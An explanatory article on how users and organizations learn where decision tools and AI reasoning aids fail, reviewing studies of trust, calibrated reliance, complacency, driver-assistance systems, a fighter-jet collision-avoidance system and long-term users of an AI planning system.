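# How organizations learn a decision tool's failure modes through repeated use

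## What does it mean to know how a decision tool fails?

A decision tool is a system that gives a score, diagnosis, forecast or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Examples include software that estimates a hospital patient's chance of readmission, a weather model that a forecaster consults, and a risk score that a child welfare worker sees next to a case file. AI reasoning aids are a newer kind of decision tool that helps people forecast, check claims, weigh evidence or analyze a question. All of these tools make mistakes. People who use one for long enough can learn which situations it gets wrong and act accordingly, and an organization can record what they learn and teach it to newcomers.

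A failure mode is a recurring way in which a tool goes wrong under conditions that someone can describe. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a readmission model that errs for young patients with low blood pressure. This is a failure mode because a doctor can see from the chart whether her patient fits the description. An error rate of one case in ten describes only the model's average accuracy, so it doesn't help her recognize the patients for whom the model errs.

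### Average accuracy and failure modes

Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, and all ten errors fall among 20 cases of one recognizable type. Outside that type the tool is always right. Inside it, the tool is right half the time. If a careful check always turns up the correct answer, a user's options look like this:

| What the user does | Cases checked | Errors caught | Correct decisions |
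|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every output | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Checks 20 cases at random | 20 | 2 on average | 92 on average |
| Checks the 20 cases of the known type | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Checks everything | 100 | 10 | 100 |

A user who knows only that a tool gets ten of 100 cases wrong has no reason to doubt one output more than another, so they must check all 100 to catch every error, and the tool saves them no work. A user who also knows that all ten errors occur in one type of case, which makes up 20 of the 100, can catch them by checking only those 20.

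The gap between the two users widens when checks are fallible, as real ones are. Suppose that checking means setting the output aside and using one's own judgment, which is right with probability *p* on every type of case. On cases picked at random, this replaces a 90% chance of being right with *p*, so it helps only if *p* is above 0.9. On the 20 cases of the known type, it yields an average of 80 + 20*p* correct decisions in all, which beats the tool's 90 if *p* is above 0.5. A user who is right 70% of the time would lower the total to 86 on average by checking 20 random cases, but raise it to 94 by checking the 20 of the known type. In this example, a user who is less accurate than the tool can improve on its results only by knowing its failure mode.

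Some patterns of errors are harder to learn. Bansal and colleagues call the line between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong the "error boundary." A user's mental model, their picture of how a tool works and where it fails, includes a guess at this boundary. To see which boundaries people can learn, the researchers put online workers on a simulated assembly line where an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing a button that computed the true answer. At those rates, accepting everything in the 100-case example would earn $2.00, and checking only the 20 cases of the known type would earn $3.20. The workers had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could raise their score only by learning when Marvin erred. One worker learned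 to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that Marvin failed on small circles of any color.

Workers scored lower when the errors needed a longer description, such as "red and square, or small and circular" rather than just "red and square". They struggled most when errors occurred both inside and outside the described type. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the described type and 15% of everything else, only about half the workers chose the right action, and that share barely improved. Two equally accurate tools can therefore differ considerably in how useful they are to people. The errors in the 100-case example are easier to learn because they all fall inside one type, but half the checks find nothing wrong, so a user could easily conclude that the type is safe.

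### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude about how far the tool can be expected to be right, while reliance is the behavior of acting on its output. Users can trust a tool without relying on it. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, explains that an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People may also hand work to a system simply to lighten their own load, whatever they think of it, as Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) point out in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*.

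Trust and reliance are still connected. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues had 208 people use an AI fact-checker and decide, for each claim, whether to use its verdict or call for more research. People who reported more trust in the system tended to use its explanations more, while those who reported less tended to rely more on the underlying evidence. But the connection can be loose. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had undergraduates discuss science and logic questions with an AI assistant. One group's assistant argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and the students saw the correct answer each time. They went on to rate its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them adopted its answer in the fifth conversation.

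That figure needs some discounting, because the researchers chose a question for the fifth conversation on which the student felt especially unsure, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. When they repeated the experiment with questions that participants had answered confidently, 21% followed the discredited assistant. So people act on a bad record, but less than their own ratings would suggest, and least when they are unsure of their own answer. Everyday use seems to show the same gap between opinion and behavior. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) voiced doubts about AI's competence but relied on it heavily anyway, apparently because asking a human expert was socially harder.

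Over-reliance is acting on a tool's wrong output when the user could have caught the error. Complacency is checking a tool's output less than its error rate warrants. A person can be complacent for months without over-relying on a tool, if it happens to be right whenever they don't check. Lee and See recount a case where the unchecked tool was wrong. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe the reverse mistake, under-reliance, in paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

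Trust can also be accurate overall but too coarse to be useful. Lee and See used the term functional specificity for the degree to which a person's trust reflects the abilities of a system's separate parts, as opposed to the system as a whole. A user in the 100-case example who expects the tool to be right 90% of the time has an accurate level of trust but no functional specificity, which they would gain by learning a failure mode.

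### How researchers measure calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance means following the tool where it tends to be right and checking or overriding it where it tends to be wrong. Measuring it takes a set of cases with known answers and two separate scores: how often people follow the tool's correct outputs, and how often they override its incorrect ones. For a decision with two options, overall accuracy is a weighted sum of the two. If the tool is right in a share *a* of cases, then

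accuracy = *a* × (share of correct outputs followed) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong outputs overridden).

Most tools are right far more often than they are wrong, so anything that makes people agree with a tool more often will tend to make their decisions more accurate, even if they become worse at spotting its errors.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and on the specifications, each with a written explanation. Accuracy was 61.8% with the overall verdict alone and 66.9% with the fuller display. People who saw the fuller display followed 77.4% of correct advice, compared with 67.8% in the other group, but they overrode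 only 35.4% of wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. The drop in overriding is less certain than the rise in following, because the experiment contained three times as many correct outputs as wrong ones, and the differences in overriding across all four versions of the display were within the range of chance. Still, there is no sign that the fuller display helped people tell good advice from bad. A participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, better than any group's average.

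When people's reliance on a tool becomes better calibrated, both scores should rise, and in one study they did. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and found the right answer themselves in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. Those who also read the AI's explanation reached 89.2% and 47.5%. Each group had only 20 people, and even those who read explanations failed to find the right answer in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers found no such benefit from explanations in a smaller study of visual puzzles, with 27 people. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but adding an explanation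 left accuracy about the same and made people more confident, so a questionnaire about confidence would have wrongly suggested that they had improved.

The two-score method cannot show whether the tool influenced someone who followed a correct output, because that person may have reached the same answer alone. Many researchers therefore ask for an answer before showing the output, then look at what people do when the two differ. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only these cases of initial disagreement and calculates acceptance separately for correct and incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed collected a first answer this way. This approach suits a laboratory better than an office, where staff usually see the score and the case file together and leave no record of what they would have decided without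 the score.

Trust questionnaires have a different weakness. In the 96 studies of trust calibration that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, the most common method was to check whether people gave a more reliable system higher ratings than a less reliable one. If they did, the researchers counted their trust as calibrated. But people could pass this test even if both ratings were far too high or far too low.

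The bigger problem for understanding how organizations learn is whom these studies observed and for how long. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among their 96. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and the two reviewers describe the development of reliance over time as under-explored. Neither score shows why a user overrides an output. Two users can override the same share of wrong outputs, one because she knows the failure mode and the other because he is suspicious of everything on certain days. To tell them apart, a researcher has to break the scores down by type of case and see whether each user checks the types where the tool tends to err.

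### One user, a team, an organization

Knowledge of a failure mode can exist at three levels, which are easy to confuse. The lowest is a single user's mental model. In the forum post *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, a user of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, describes correcting errors as they came up, then noticing that the same kinds of mistake recurred in predictable circumstances, and naming them over more than 80 sessions. More often, a user who spots an error makes a workaround, correcting it in that one case without reporting it, so the decision comes out right but nobody else learns about the error.

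At the next level, a team shares the knowledge. Psychologists say that team members have shared mental models when they have similar pictures of their task and of one another. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) notes that research on human teams has linked the quality of these models to better performance. Much of the sharing is informal. Lee and See list reputation and gossip among the influences on people's trust in a system before they have used it themselves. A casual warning that the tool is unreliable on small cases can save a new colleague weeks of trial and error, but it can also be wrong or out of date, and it reaches only the people present.

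An organization knows a failure mode when its records, training and rules preserve that knowledge after staff leave. In the 100-case example, it would have a log of the ten errors and their circumstances, training that shows new staff how to recognize the risky type of case, and a rule that someone checks every case of that type. A fair test is whether the 20 cases would still be checked if everyone who had discovered the pattern left. Organizations can also build such records before users run into errors. They can use silent running, in which the tool runs on live cases and its outputs are recorded but not shown to the people who decide, or replay, in which it runs on past cases with known outcomes and later information is withheld.

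The time it takes institutions to learn how AI reasoning aids fail may determine how soon they can use them well, which is one argument for starting early. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people reliably learned to tell a good assistant from a bad one only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Users may have to wait months for that feedback on a forecast, and may never get it on an analysis of an open-ended question.

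## How does a user's reliance change after the tool is right or wrong?

People usually become more careful with a tool after seeing it make a mistake, and less careful after seeing it get many cases right in a row. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) described these reactions as two feedback loops in *Misuse of automation* and ran an experiment to observe both. Other researchers have found in similar experiments, most lasting hours rather than months, that errors lower trust. It is much harder to tell from their results whether users learn which cases a tool gets wrong or only trust it less in every case.

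### The two feedback loops

In the positive loop, correct advice raises the user's trust in the tool, and the user puts less effort into checking the next output. If that output is also correct, checking less has done no harm, so the user checks even less the next time. A highly reliable tool gives the user few reasons to start checking more. Consistent with this, operators in the simulated control task of *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) monitored the automation less the more they trusted it.

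In the negative loop, a user who notices an error trusts the tool less and goes back to checking its output. In a longer account of the same research, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) predicted that failures would have much stronger effects than successes, because earlier experiments had shown that a single failure could lower trust considerably.

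The reliance a user builds up when the tool is right can keep them from cutting back when it is wrong. A user who has stopped checking is less likely to notice an error, and if nobody later tells them the right answer, they will count the wrong output as another success.

Both loops also operate through the user's overall trust in the tool. For years, a user in the earlier 100-case example could check more after every error and less after every run of successes without noticing that all the errors occur in one type of case.

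### The life-support experiment

Reichenbach and colleagues had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system while doing two side tasks. When a part failed, a red alarm came on and an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. The student could confirm the diagnosis, and the aid would then carry out the repair, or first check raw data such as tank levels and flow rates. Each reading appeared for ten seconds after a mouse click. The students had spent about four hours learning the system, including how to diagnose faults by hand, and had passed a test. The researchers had also told them that the aid was reliable but imperfect, and that they should always cross-check it.

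For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the session was wrong. Some students then received five correct diagnoses over half an hour, and others received 20 over two hours. Finally the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped once the student had accepted or rejected it. The number who accepted it in each group was:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
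|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing the tool fail once seems to have made students much less likely to follow its next piece of wrong advice. Reichenbach and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but only 11 students made this error. An exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a probability of just under 5% that a gap this large would arise by chance. One more error among the students who had seen a failure would have raised that probability above 5%, the conventional limit for significance.

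Nearly all of the difference comes from the half-hour sessions. In the two-hour sessions, three students who had not encountered an earlier failure followed the wrong advice, as did two who had. These counts are too small to show whether the protective effect of an earlier failure lasted two hours or wore off.

About as many students followed the wrong advice after 20 correct diagnoses as after five (five of 44 and six of 44), although the researchers had expected more complacency after 20. This fits poorly with the common explanation of complacency. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) attributes some over-reliance to highly reliable automation having worked properly for a long time before its first failure. Twenty cases may be too few to produce this effect, especially when users have just learned to do the task by hand and have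 been told to check everything.

The students' click records only partly support the theory. Among students who worked for two hours, those who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4% of the data they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not seen one. Neither group's checking fell significantly during that time. The positive loop therefore appeared in the students' trust ratings, which rose with correct advice, but not in their checking.

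After the early failure, trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover fully, while checking stayed close to its maximum throughout. Someone who looked only at the trust ratings would have concluded that the students were forgetting the failure. The 97.4% figure covers only correct diagnoses, so these students had also become more careful with the aid's good advice, since a single failure gave them no way to work out a pattern in its errors.

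In another experiment, with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues did see some checking decline, especially the checks that took the most work. Students gradually stopped looking at data that were useful but not essential, a sensible way to save effort, while still viewing a little over 90% of the essential data. But for the most complex faults, verifying a diagnosis also meant trying out control actions and watching their effects, and students with the most highly automated version of the aid tended to skip those steps.

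### Users who looked at the evidence and still erred

In the experiment with 88 students, 11 accepted the aid's final wrong diagnosis. Six of them had skipped some of the data that would have exposed the error, but the other five had opened everything they needed. When Reichenbach and colleagues questioned the students immediately afterwards, four of these five could not correctly report what they had just seen. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The fifth student knew that the data contradicted the aid, followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling the data.

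The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It was even more common in the experiment with 56 students, where 11 of the 18 people who followed wrong advice had checked all the necessary data. Manzey and colleagues found that students who caught the error slowed down sharply when they reached data that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual on that data.

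An organization that counts completed checks could therefore overestimate how carefully its staff review a tool's output. The five students, for example, would have passed a check based on their mouse clicks. Requiring people to open the evidence may also not be enough to start the negative loop, since a user who looks at it without taking anything in will not discover the failure.

### Why errors move trust more than successes

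Researchers had found well before these experiments that failures have stronger effects than successes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an influential study by Lee and Moray (1992). Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Their trust rose slowly while a pump worked, then dropped steeply when it failed on the 26th and 40th of the 50 main trials.

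Two failures are very few, so Yang and colleagues studied a less reliable aid. They showed 75 people a long series of pictures, then gave them 40 pairs and asked which picture in each pair they had seen before. Participants answered, received a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether that answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid. On a scale from 0 to 100, their trust changed by these average amounts:

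| Participant's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In comparisons where only the aid's recommendation differed, an error moved trust about three times as much as a success. Researchers often call this a negativity bias, but some of it is what a careful person would do. Suppose a user simply keeps a tally of how often the tool has been right. If it has been right in a share *p* of *n* cases, then

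- another success raises the tally by (1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1);
- another failure lowers it by *p*/(*n* + 1).

A failure therefore moves the tally *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much as a success. For a tool that is right 80% of the time, that is four times as much, so a ratio of three does not indicate overreaction. But participants were not just keeping a tally. If they had been, the ratio would have been about two for the least reliable aid and nine for the most reliable, whereas Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes.

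Participants showed a clearer bias in judging wrong advice by its outcome. When they first chose the right picture and the aid then recommended the wrong one, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched and by 3.7 if they kept their answer, even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both situations. The outcome made no significant difference when the advice was correct.

This bias could slow learning about failure modes. An error the user catches reveals as much about where the tool fails as one that does damage, but it makes less of an impression. People who are good at catching errors may be especially likely to correct them and think no more about them.

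### Trust over three sessions

A run of successes or failures may affect users differently when it is spread over several days than when it happens in one sitting. In Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues' *Second chance for a first impression?* (2021), 201 people searched for housing on a mock website in three sessions, two days apart. Each search had 12 listings, only one of which met every requirement, and people earned a bonus for finding it. They could ask the system for a suggestion and then either submit it or open the listing to check it. The system was either always right or always wrong within a session, and each of the eight groups received a different sequence of right and wrong sessions.

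First impressions had some effect. People who had one good session followed by two bad ones reported more trust on average than people who had two bad ones followed by a good one. But among the groups with two good sessions, the order made no significant difference. People whose first session was bad regained trust when the system improved, and their trust rose again between the second and third sessions. A bad start doesn't seem to reduce trust permanently if people keep using the tool.

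In the group that received only wrong suggestions, the share of people who asked for one fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last, and users who stop consulting a tool cannot find out that it has improved.

Users who did ask for a suggestion were fairly good at judging it. On average, 62% submitted the suggestion when it was right and 15% when it was wrong. Even in the group that had just had two bad sessions, about 70% of those who opened a right suggestion in the third session submitted it. They hadn't learned where the system failed, and it didn't fail more often on any type of listing. They could still judge a suggestion by comparing the listing with the requirements. Users of a forecast or a diagnosis rarely have such an easy check, so they have more to gain from knowing the tool's failure modes.

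### Less trust everywhere, or only where the tool fails?

The assembly-line experiment by Bansal and colleagues was able to show people learning a failure mode because the tool's errors followed a pattern and the researchers recorded when each worker overrode it. Most experiments on trust lack one or both of these features, so they cannot show whether people learned when the tool fails or just came to trust it less overall.

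Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, came close to having both. They had 130 people steer a marker on a screen while watching for human figures in drone photographs, over 100 trials. A detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each trial, and participants could switch to the photographs to check, at the cost of neglecting the steering. After each trial they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it. The researchers modeled each person's trust as

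trust = (*a* + *sS*) / (*a* + *sS* + *b* + *fF*),

where *S* and *F* are the numbers of successes and failures so far, *s* and *f* are the weights that the person gives to each, and *a* and *b* represent their attitude before they started.

This formula has only one term for failures, so a false alarm and a missed threat lower trust by the same amount. It still closely fitted the trust ratings of 116 of the 130 people. Of these, 91 adjusted their trust according to the detector's record, and the researchers called the other 25 disbelievers because their trust stayed very low. The remaining 14 people's trust swung too widely for the formula to fit.

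The disbelievers, who were suspicious of the tool in general, checked the photographs in 78% of trials, compared with 51% in the largest group, but did not detect threats significantly better. Their steering was worse, and they finished with an average of 963 points, compared with 1,082 for the largest group.

Some participants could have done better by learning a simple pattern. The least reliable version of the detector was right in 62 of 100 trials, but its two announcements were far from equally reliable:

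| Announcement | Times given | Times right | Times wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 44 | 8 | 36 |
| "Clear" | 56 | 54 | 2 |

A participant who noticed this could have caught 36 of the 38 errors by checking only the "Danger" announcements. Chung and Yang report how often people checked overall, but not for each announcement, so their results do not show whether anyone did this.

A similar problem affects Anthis, Cha and colleagues' *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), one of the first experiments to vary both how many errors a generative AI system makes and on what kind of task. In the experiment, 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and its failures were all among either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams,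 where each success earned them 50 cents.

People who had seen more errors bid less, averaging 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors. The decline is small. Participants who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about their average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The low bids after a single error may partly reflect participants' doubts about themselves, since they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on simple diagrams and those who saw them on complex ones, although the researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more.

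Participants may have learned where the tool failed despite this result. Someone who saw it fail on the five most complex diagrams and learned the pattern perfectly would bid almost 50 cents on simple diagrams and nothing on complex ones. Over an even mix of the two, their average bid would be about 25 cents, the same as that of someone who had learned only that the tool fails half the time. Anthis and colleagues compared average bids across all the new diagrams, so they could not distinguish between these two people. Comparing bids on simple and complex diagrams separately would show which participants had learned the pattern. The researchers propose a further experiment in which some error patterns are easier to notice than others.

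*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 59 nurses and nine physicians read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with an AI recommendation. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it had been correct, gaining or losing ten points.

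Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about a sixth of the right ones (112 of 680). The second figure includes some decisions that participants did not record before a time limit, which the researchers counted as rejections. Without those decisions, it is 13%. Before they saw the answer, participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale. So they often had some sense that the advice was doubtful but still accepted it.

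Choudhury and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between participants' trust in right and wrong AI recommendations widened as they worked through the cases, as it should have if practice had taught them to recognize the AI's mistakes. Trust declined over time in one of the two sets of cases, for right and wrong recommendations alike as far as the data show, and held steady in the other. This looks more like a change in general trust than like learning about particular errors. But participants had little to learn from, because the wrong recommendations came at fixed points in the sequence and were not tied to any stated type of patient. With 68 people and 21 cases each, the study could also have missed a modest improvement.

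In an exploratory analysis, participants with more than ten years of clinical experience showed a wider gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations. The gap was narrower on cases that participants found difficult. If a larger study confirms this pattern, it would suggest that these clinicians recognized bad advice by using their medical knowledge and learned little about the AI from 21 rounds of feedback.

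## What do people learn about a tool over months of real use?

People who use a tool for months learn much more about the limits they run into than about the ones they don't. Some also watch the tool less closely as they get used to it. The most detailed evidence comes from drivers, because few researchers have followed the users of other tools for long. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that help people make decisions, and only 51 (19%) dealt with how people's behavior changes with continued use. Most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*.

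### Drivers learn the limits they meet

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a speed the driver chooses and slows it down behind slower traffic. Unlike a decision tool, it acts on its own while the driver supervises, but its failure modes are easy to describe. For example, it may not detect a stopped vehicle or a motorcycle riding to one side of the lane. Drivers who are watching the road can also see many of its mistakes as they happen, so it should be one of the easier automated systems to learn about from experience.

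Beggiato and colleagues (2015) asked 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control to drive the same route ten times over two months. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the experiment and reports that the drivers learned quickly in the first drive and that their learning leveled off after the fifth, when they had covered about 115 miles (185 km). They didn't get worse in the later drives, but they seemed less aware of system limits they hadn't observed themselves.

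The leveling off could mean that the drivers had learned how the system fails, or only that they had seen most of the failures likely on this route. Similarly, a team that stops finding new problems with a tool after a few weeks may know the tool well, or may have seen only the ordinary cases.

Carney and colleagues recruited 39 drivers who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks, and tested their knowledge of the system six times over six months. The test had 20 true-or-false statements and three traffic scenes in which drivers had to predict what the car would do. Eight of these 23 questions were about what the system does and 15 were about its limits. Drivers also rated their confidence in each true-or-false answer. Every week, they reported how many miles they had driven with the system on and whether it had done anything they didn't understand.

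The drivers' scores rose overall during the six months, mainly because they learned more about the system's limits. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's 2022 summary of the study, drivers fall into four groups by whether their knowledge and confidence were high or low. Only the two high-knowledge groups improved, and some drivers in the low-knowledge groups knew less at the end than at the start.

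One of these groups combined low knowledge with high confidence, which the foundation considers perhaps the most concerning result. A driver who is sure that the car will brake for a traffic cone has no reason to check or to be ready to brake. If no cone ever appears in her lane, she will be just as sure after six months of driving. The study did not test this explanation, but it would account for confident drivers who learn nothing from long use. It also suggests that an organization should be careful about letting its most confident users teach others unless it has tested what they know.

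After six months, 30 of the drivers took a 40-minute drive in a simulator that included situations the system could not handle. (The other nine could not attend because of the COVID-19 pandemic.) Their test scores did not predict how well they responded. The foundation attributes this to the small number of drivers. An earlier experiment by the same research group supports that explanation, because drivers with poor mental models reacted more slowly, or not at all, in some situations where the system did not work. Knowing a limit is probably linked to acting on it, but a questionnaire is only weak evidence of what a driver will do.

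The earlier experiment had also trained one group of drivers thoroughly and given another only nominal training. The new owners ended up between the two in both what they knew and how they drove. Carney, Gaspar and Horrey conclude in *Longer-term exposure vs training* that even the drivers who improved over six months of use did not reach the level of people who had received a short but extensive introduction. The groups came from separate studies, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

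Half a year of driving probably taught so little partly because most of it was uneventful. *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulator study of 16 people who were new to adaptive cruise control, an advanced driver assistance system (ADAS). All drove four times, about a week apart, with five test situations in each session. One group met only routine situations, such as a slow vehicle ahead, while the other also met rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes.

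Both groups kept improving through the fourth session, but the drivers who met rare situations understood the system as well after one session as the others did after four. With so few people, the exact ratio means little. The test may also have favored the drivers who met rare situations, if it covered situations that only they had seen. Still, the result agrees with a larger study by Novakazi and others (2020), which Carney and colleagues cite. That study combined driving data from 132 people with interviews of 12 of them. In that study, situations that challenged drivers' understanding of the system helped them form a correct picture of it.

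How long someone has used a tool is a poor measure of how well they know it, because two analysts who started on the same day may have met different failures. A newcomer who saw many failures in one week may know more than either of them. To find out who understands a tool, an organization could ask which failures each person has seen, as well as how long they have used it.

### Drivers also pay less attention

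Other researchers have recorded what drivers do instead of testing what they know, and their results are less encouraging. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, studied Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with continuous steering to keep the car centered in its lane. They followed 29 drivers in three groups for four weeks, looking for moments when a driver had both hands off the wheel or was doing something else that required both eyes and hands.

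In the third and fourth weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. In two of the groups, the odds had risen since the first two weeks. Drivers in the third group did both at a high rate from the start. Reagan and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that these drivers may have spent a lot of time on the kinds of road where the system works well. Drivers in an earlier four-week trial, published by Reagan and others in 2021, were also more distracted in the second half.

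Each success seems to have made drivers check less, a positive feedback loop that earlier experiments had trouble producing in a few hours. A more charitable interpretation is that drivers learned where Pilot Assist was dependable and looked away only there. The overall odds of distraction can't rule this out, but nothing in the results shows that drivers were this selective. The researchers read the results as an argument for systems that monitor whether drivers are paying attention.

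A driver could learn a system's limits while paying less attention to it. The new owners became better at answering questions about where cruise control fails, while the Pilot Assist drivers became less likely to be looking when it failed. Neither research team measured knowledge and attention together over time, so it remains unclear whether the drivers who learn the most also keep watching.

### Fighter pilots and a system that rarely acts

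Some tools give their users almost no direct experience of success or failure. In September 2014, the US Air Force added an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to its F-16 fighters. When it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, levels the wings, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch it off. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes the plan for a four-year study of how operational pilots' trust in the system would develop, with visits to air bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea.

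In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the pilots cared most about false alarms. To avoid false alarms, engineers had asked pilots to fly toward the ground and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The engineers then set the system to act only after that point, so that it would not interrupt a pilot who was still in control. The test pilots also liked a pair of arrows on their display that move together as a collision approaches. Lyons and colleagues were more cautious about the arrows, because a pilot could use them to judge how much closer to the ground he could safely go.

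Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, report on the first year of interviews with operational pilots. They judged that pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree and kept a healthy skepticism toward it. Reports of lives saved increased trust, and pilots said that activations did not hurt the system's reputation. But pilots' comments about the display cue also suggested that it could change how they flew, which was close to what Lyons and colleagues had feared.

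The system is meant to act only in an emergency, so a pilot could fly for years without seeing it work. His trust then has to come from other people's accounts. A whole squadron can learn from one pilot's rescue, but its view of the system then depends on which stories people tell, and stories about dramatic rescues are easier to pass on than stories about minor faults.

Pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware, which Ho and colleagues list among the factors that shaped pilots' trust. This response is more specific than the general loss of trust that many laboratory studies have found after an error. A pilot who blames a broken sensor will want it repaired but will still trust the system's judgment. That is sensible if the sensor is at fault, but if the flaw is in the software, this explanation would hide a failure mode that every aircraft shares. Finding out whether pilots are right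 about a fault takes an investigation, because interviews can reveal only what they believe.

### Planners who had used an AI system for years

For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025) interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. They had the longest experience with a tool of any participants in these studies. They could clearly describe the system's imperfections and had come to trust it anyway.

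Inconsistent behavior and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted the growth of trust and made the system harder to understand and control. Even years of use may teach people little about a tool that keeps changing. To protect their colleagues' well-being, the experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct.

Suppose the system gives a driver a route that minimizes cost, and the planner changes it because the driver has just worked three exhausting days. If researchers score decisions by cost alone, standard measures of reliance would count this override as a mistaken rejection of good advice. The planner would say she has learned to add something the system leaves out. In that case the omission is a failure mode. It recurs under conditions she can describe, but it will never appear in the system's accuracy figures, because the system is accurate about the goal it was given.

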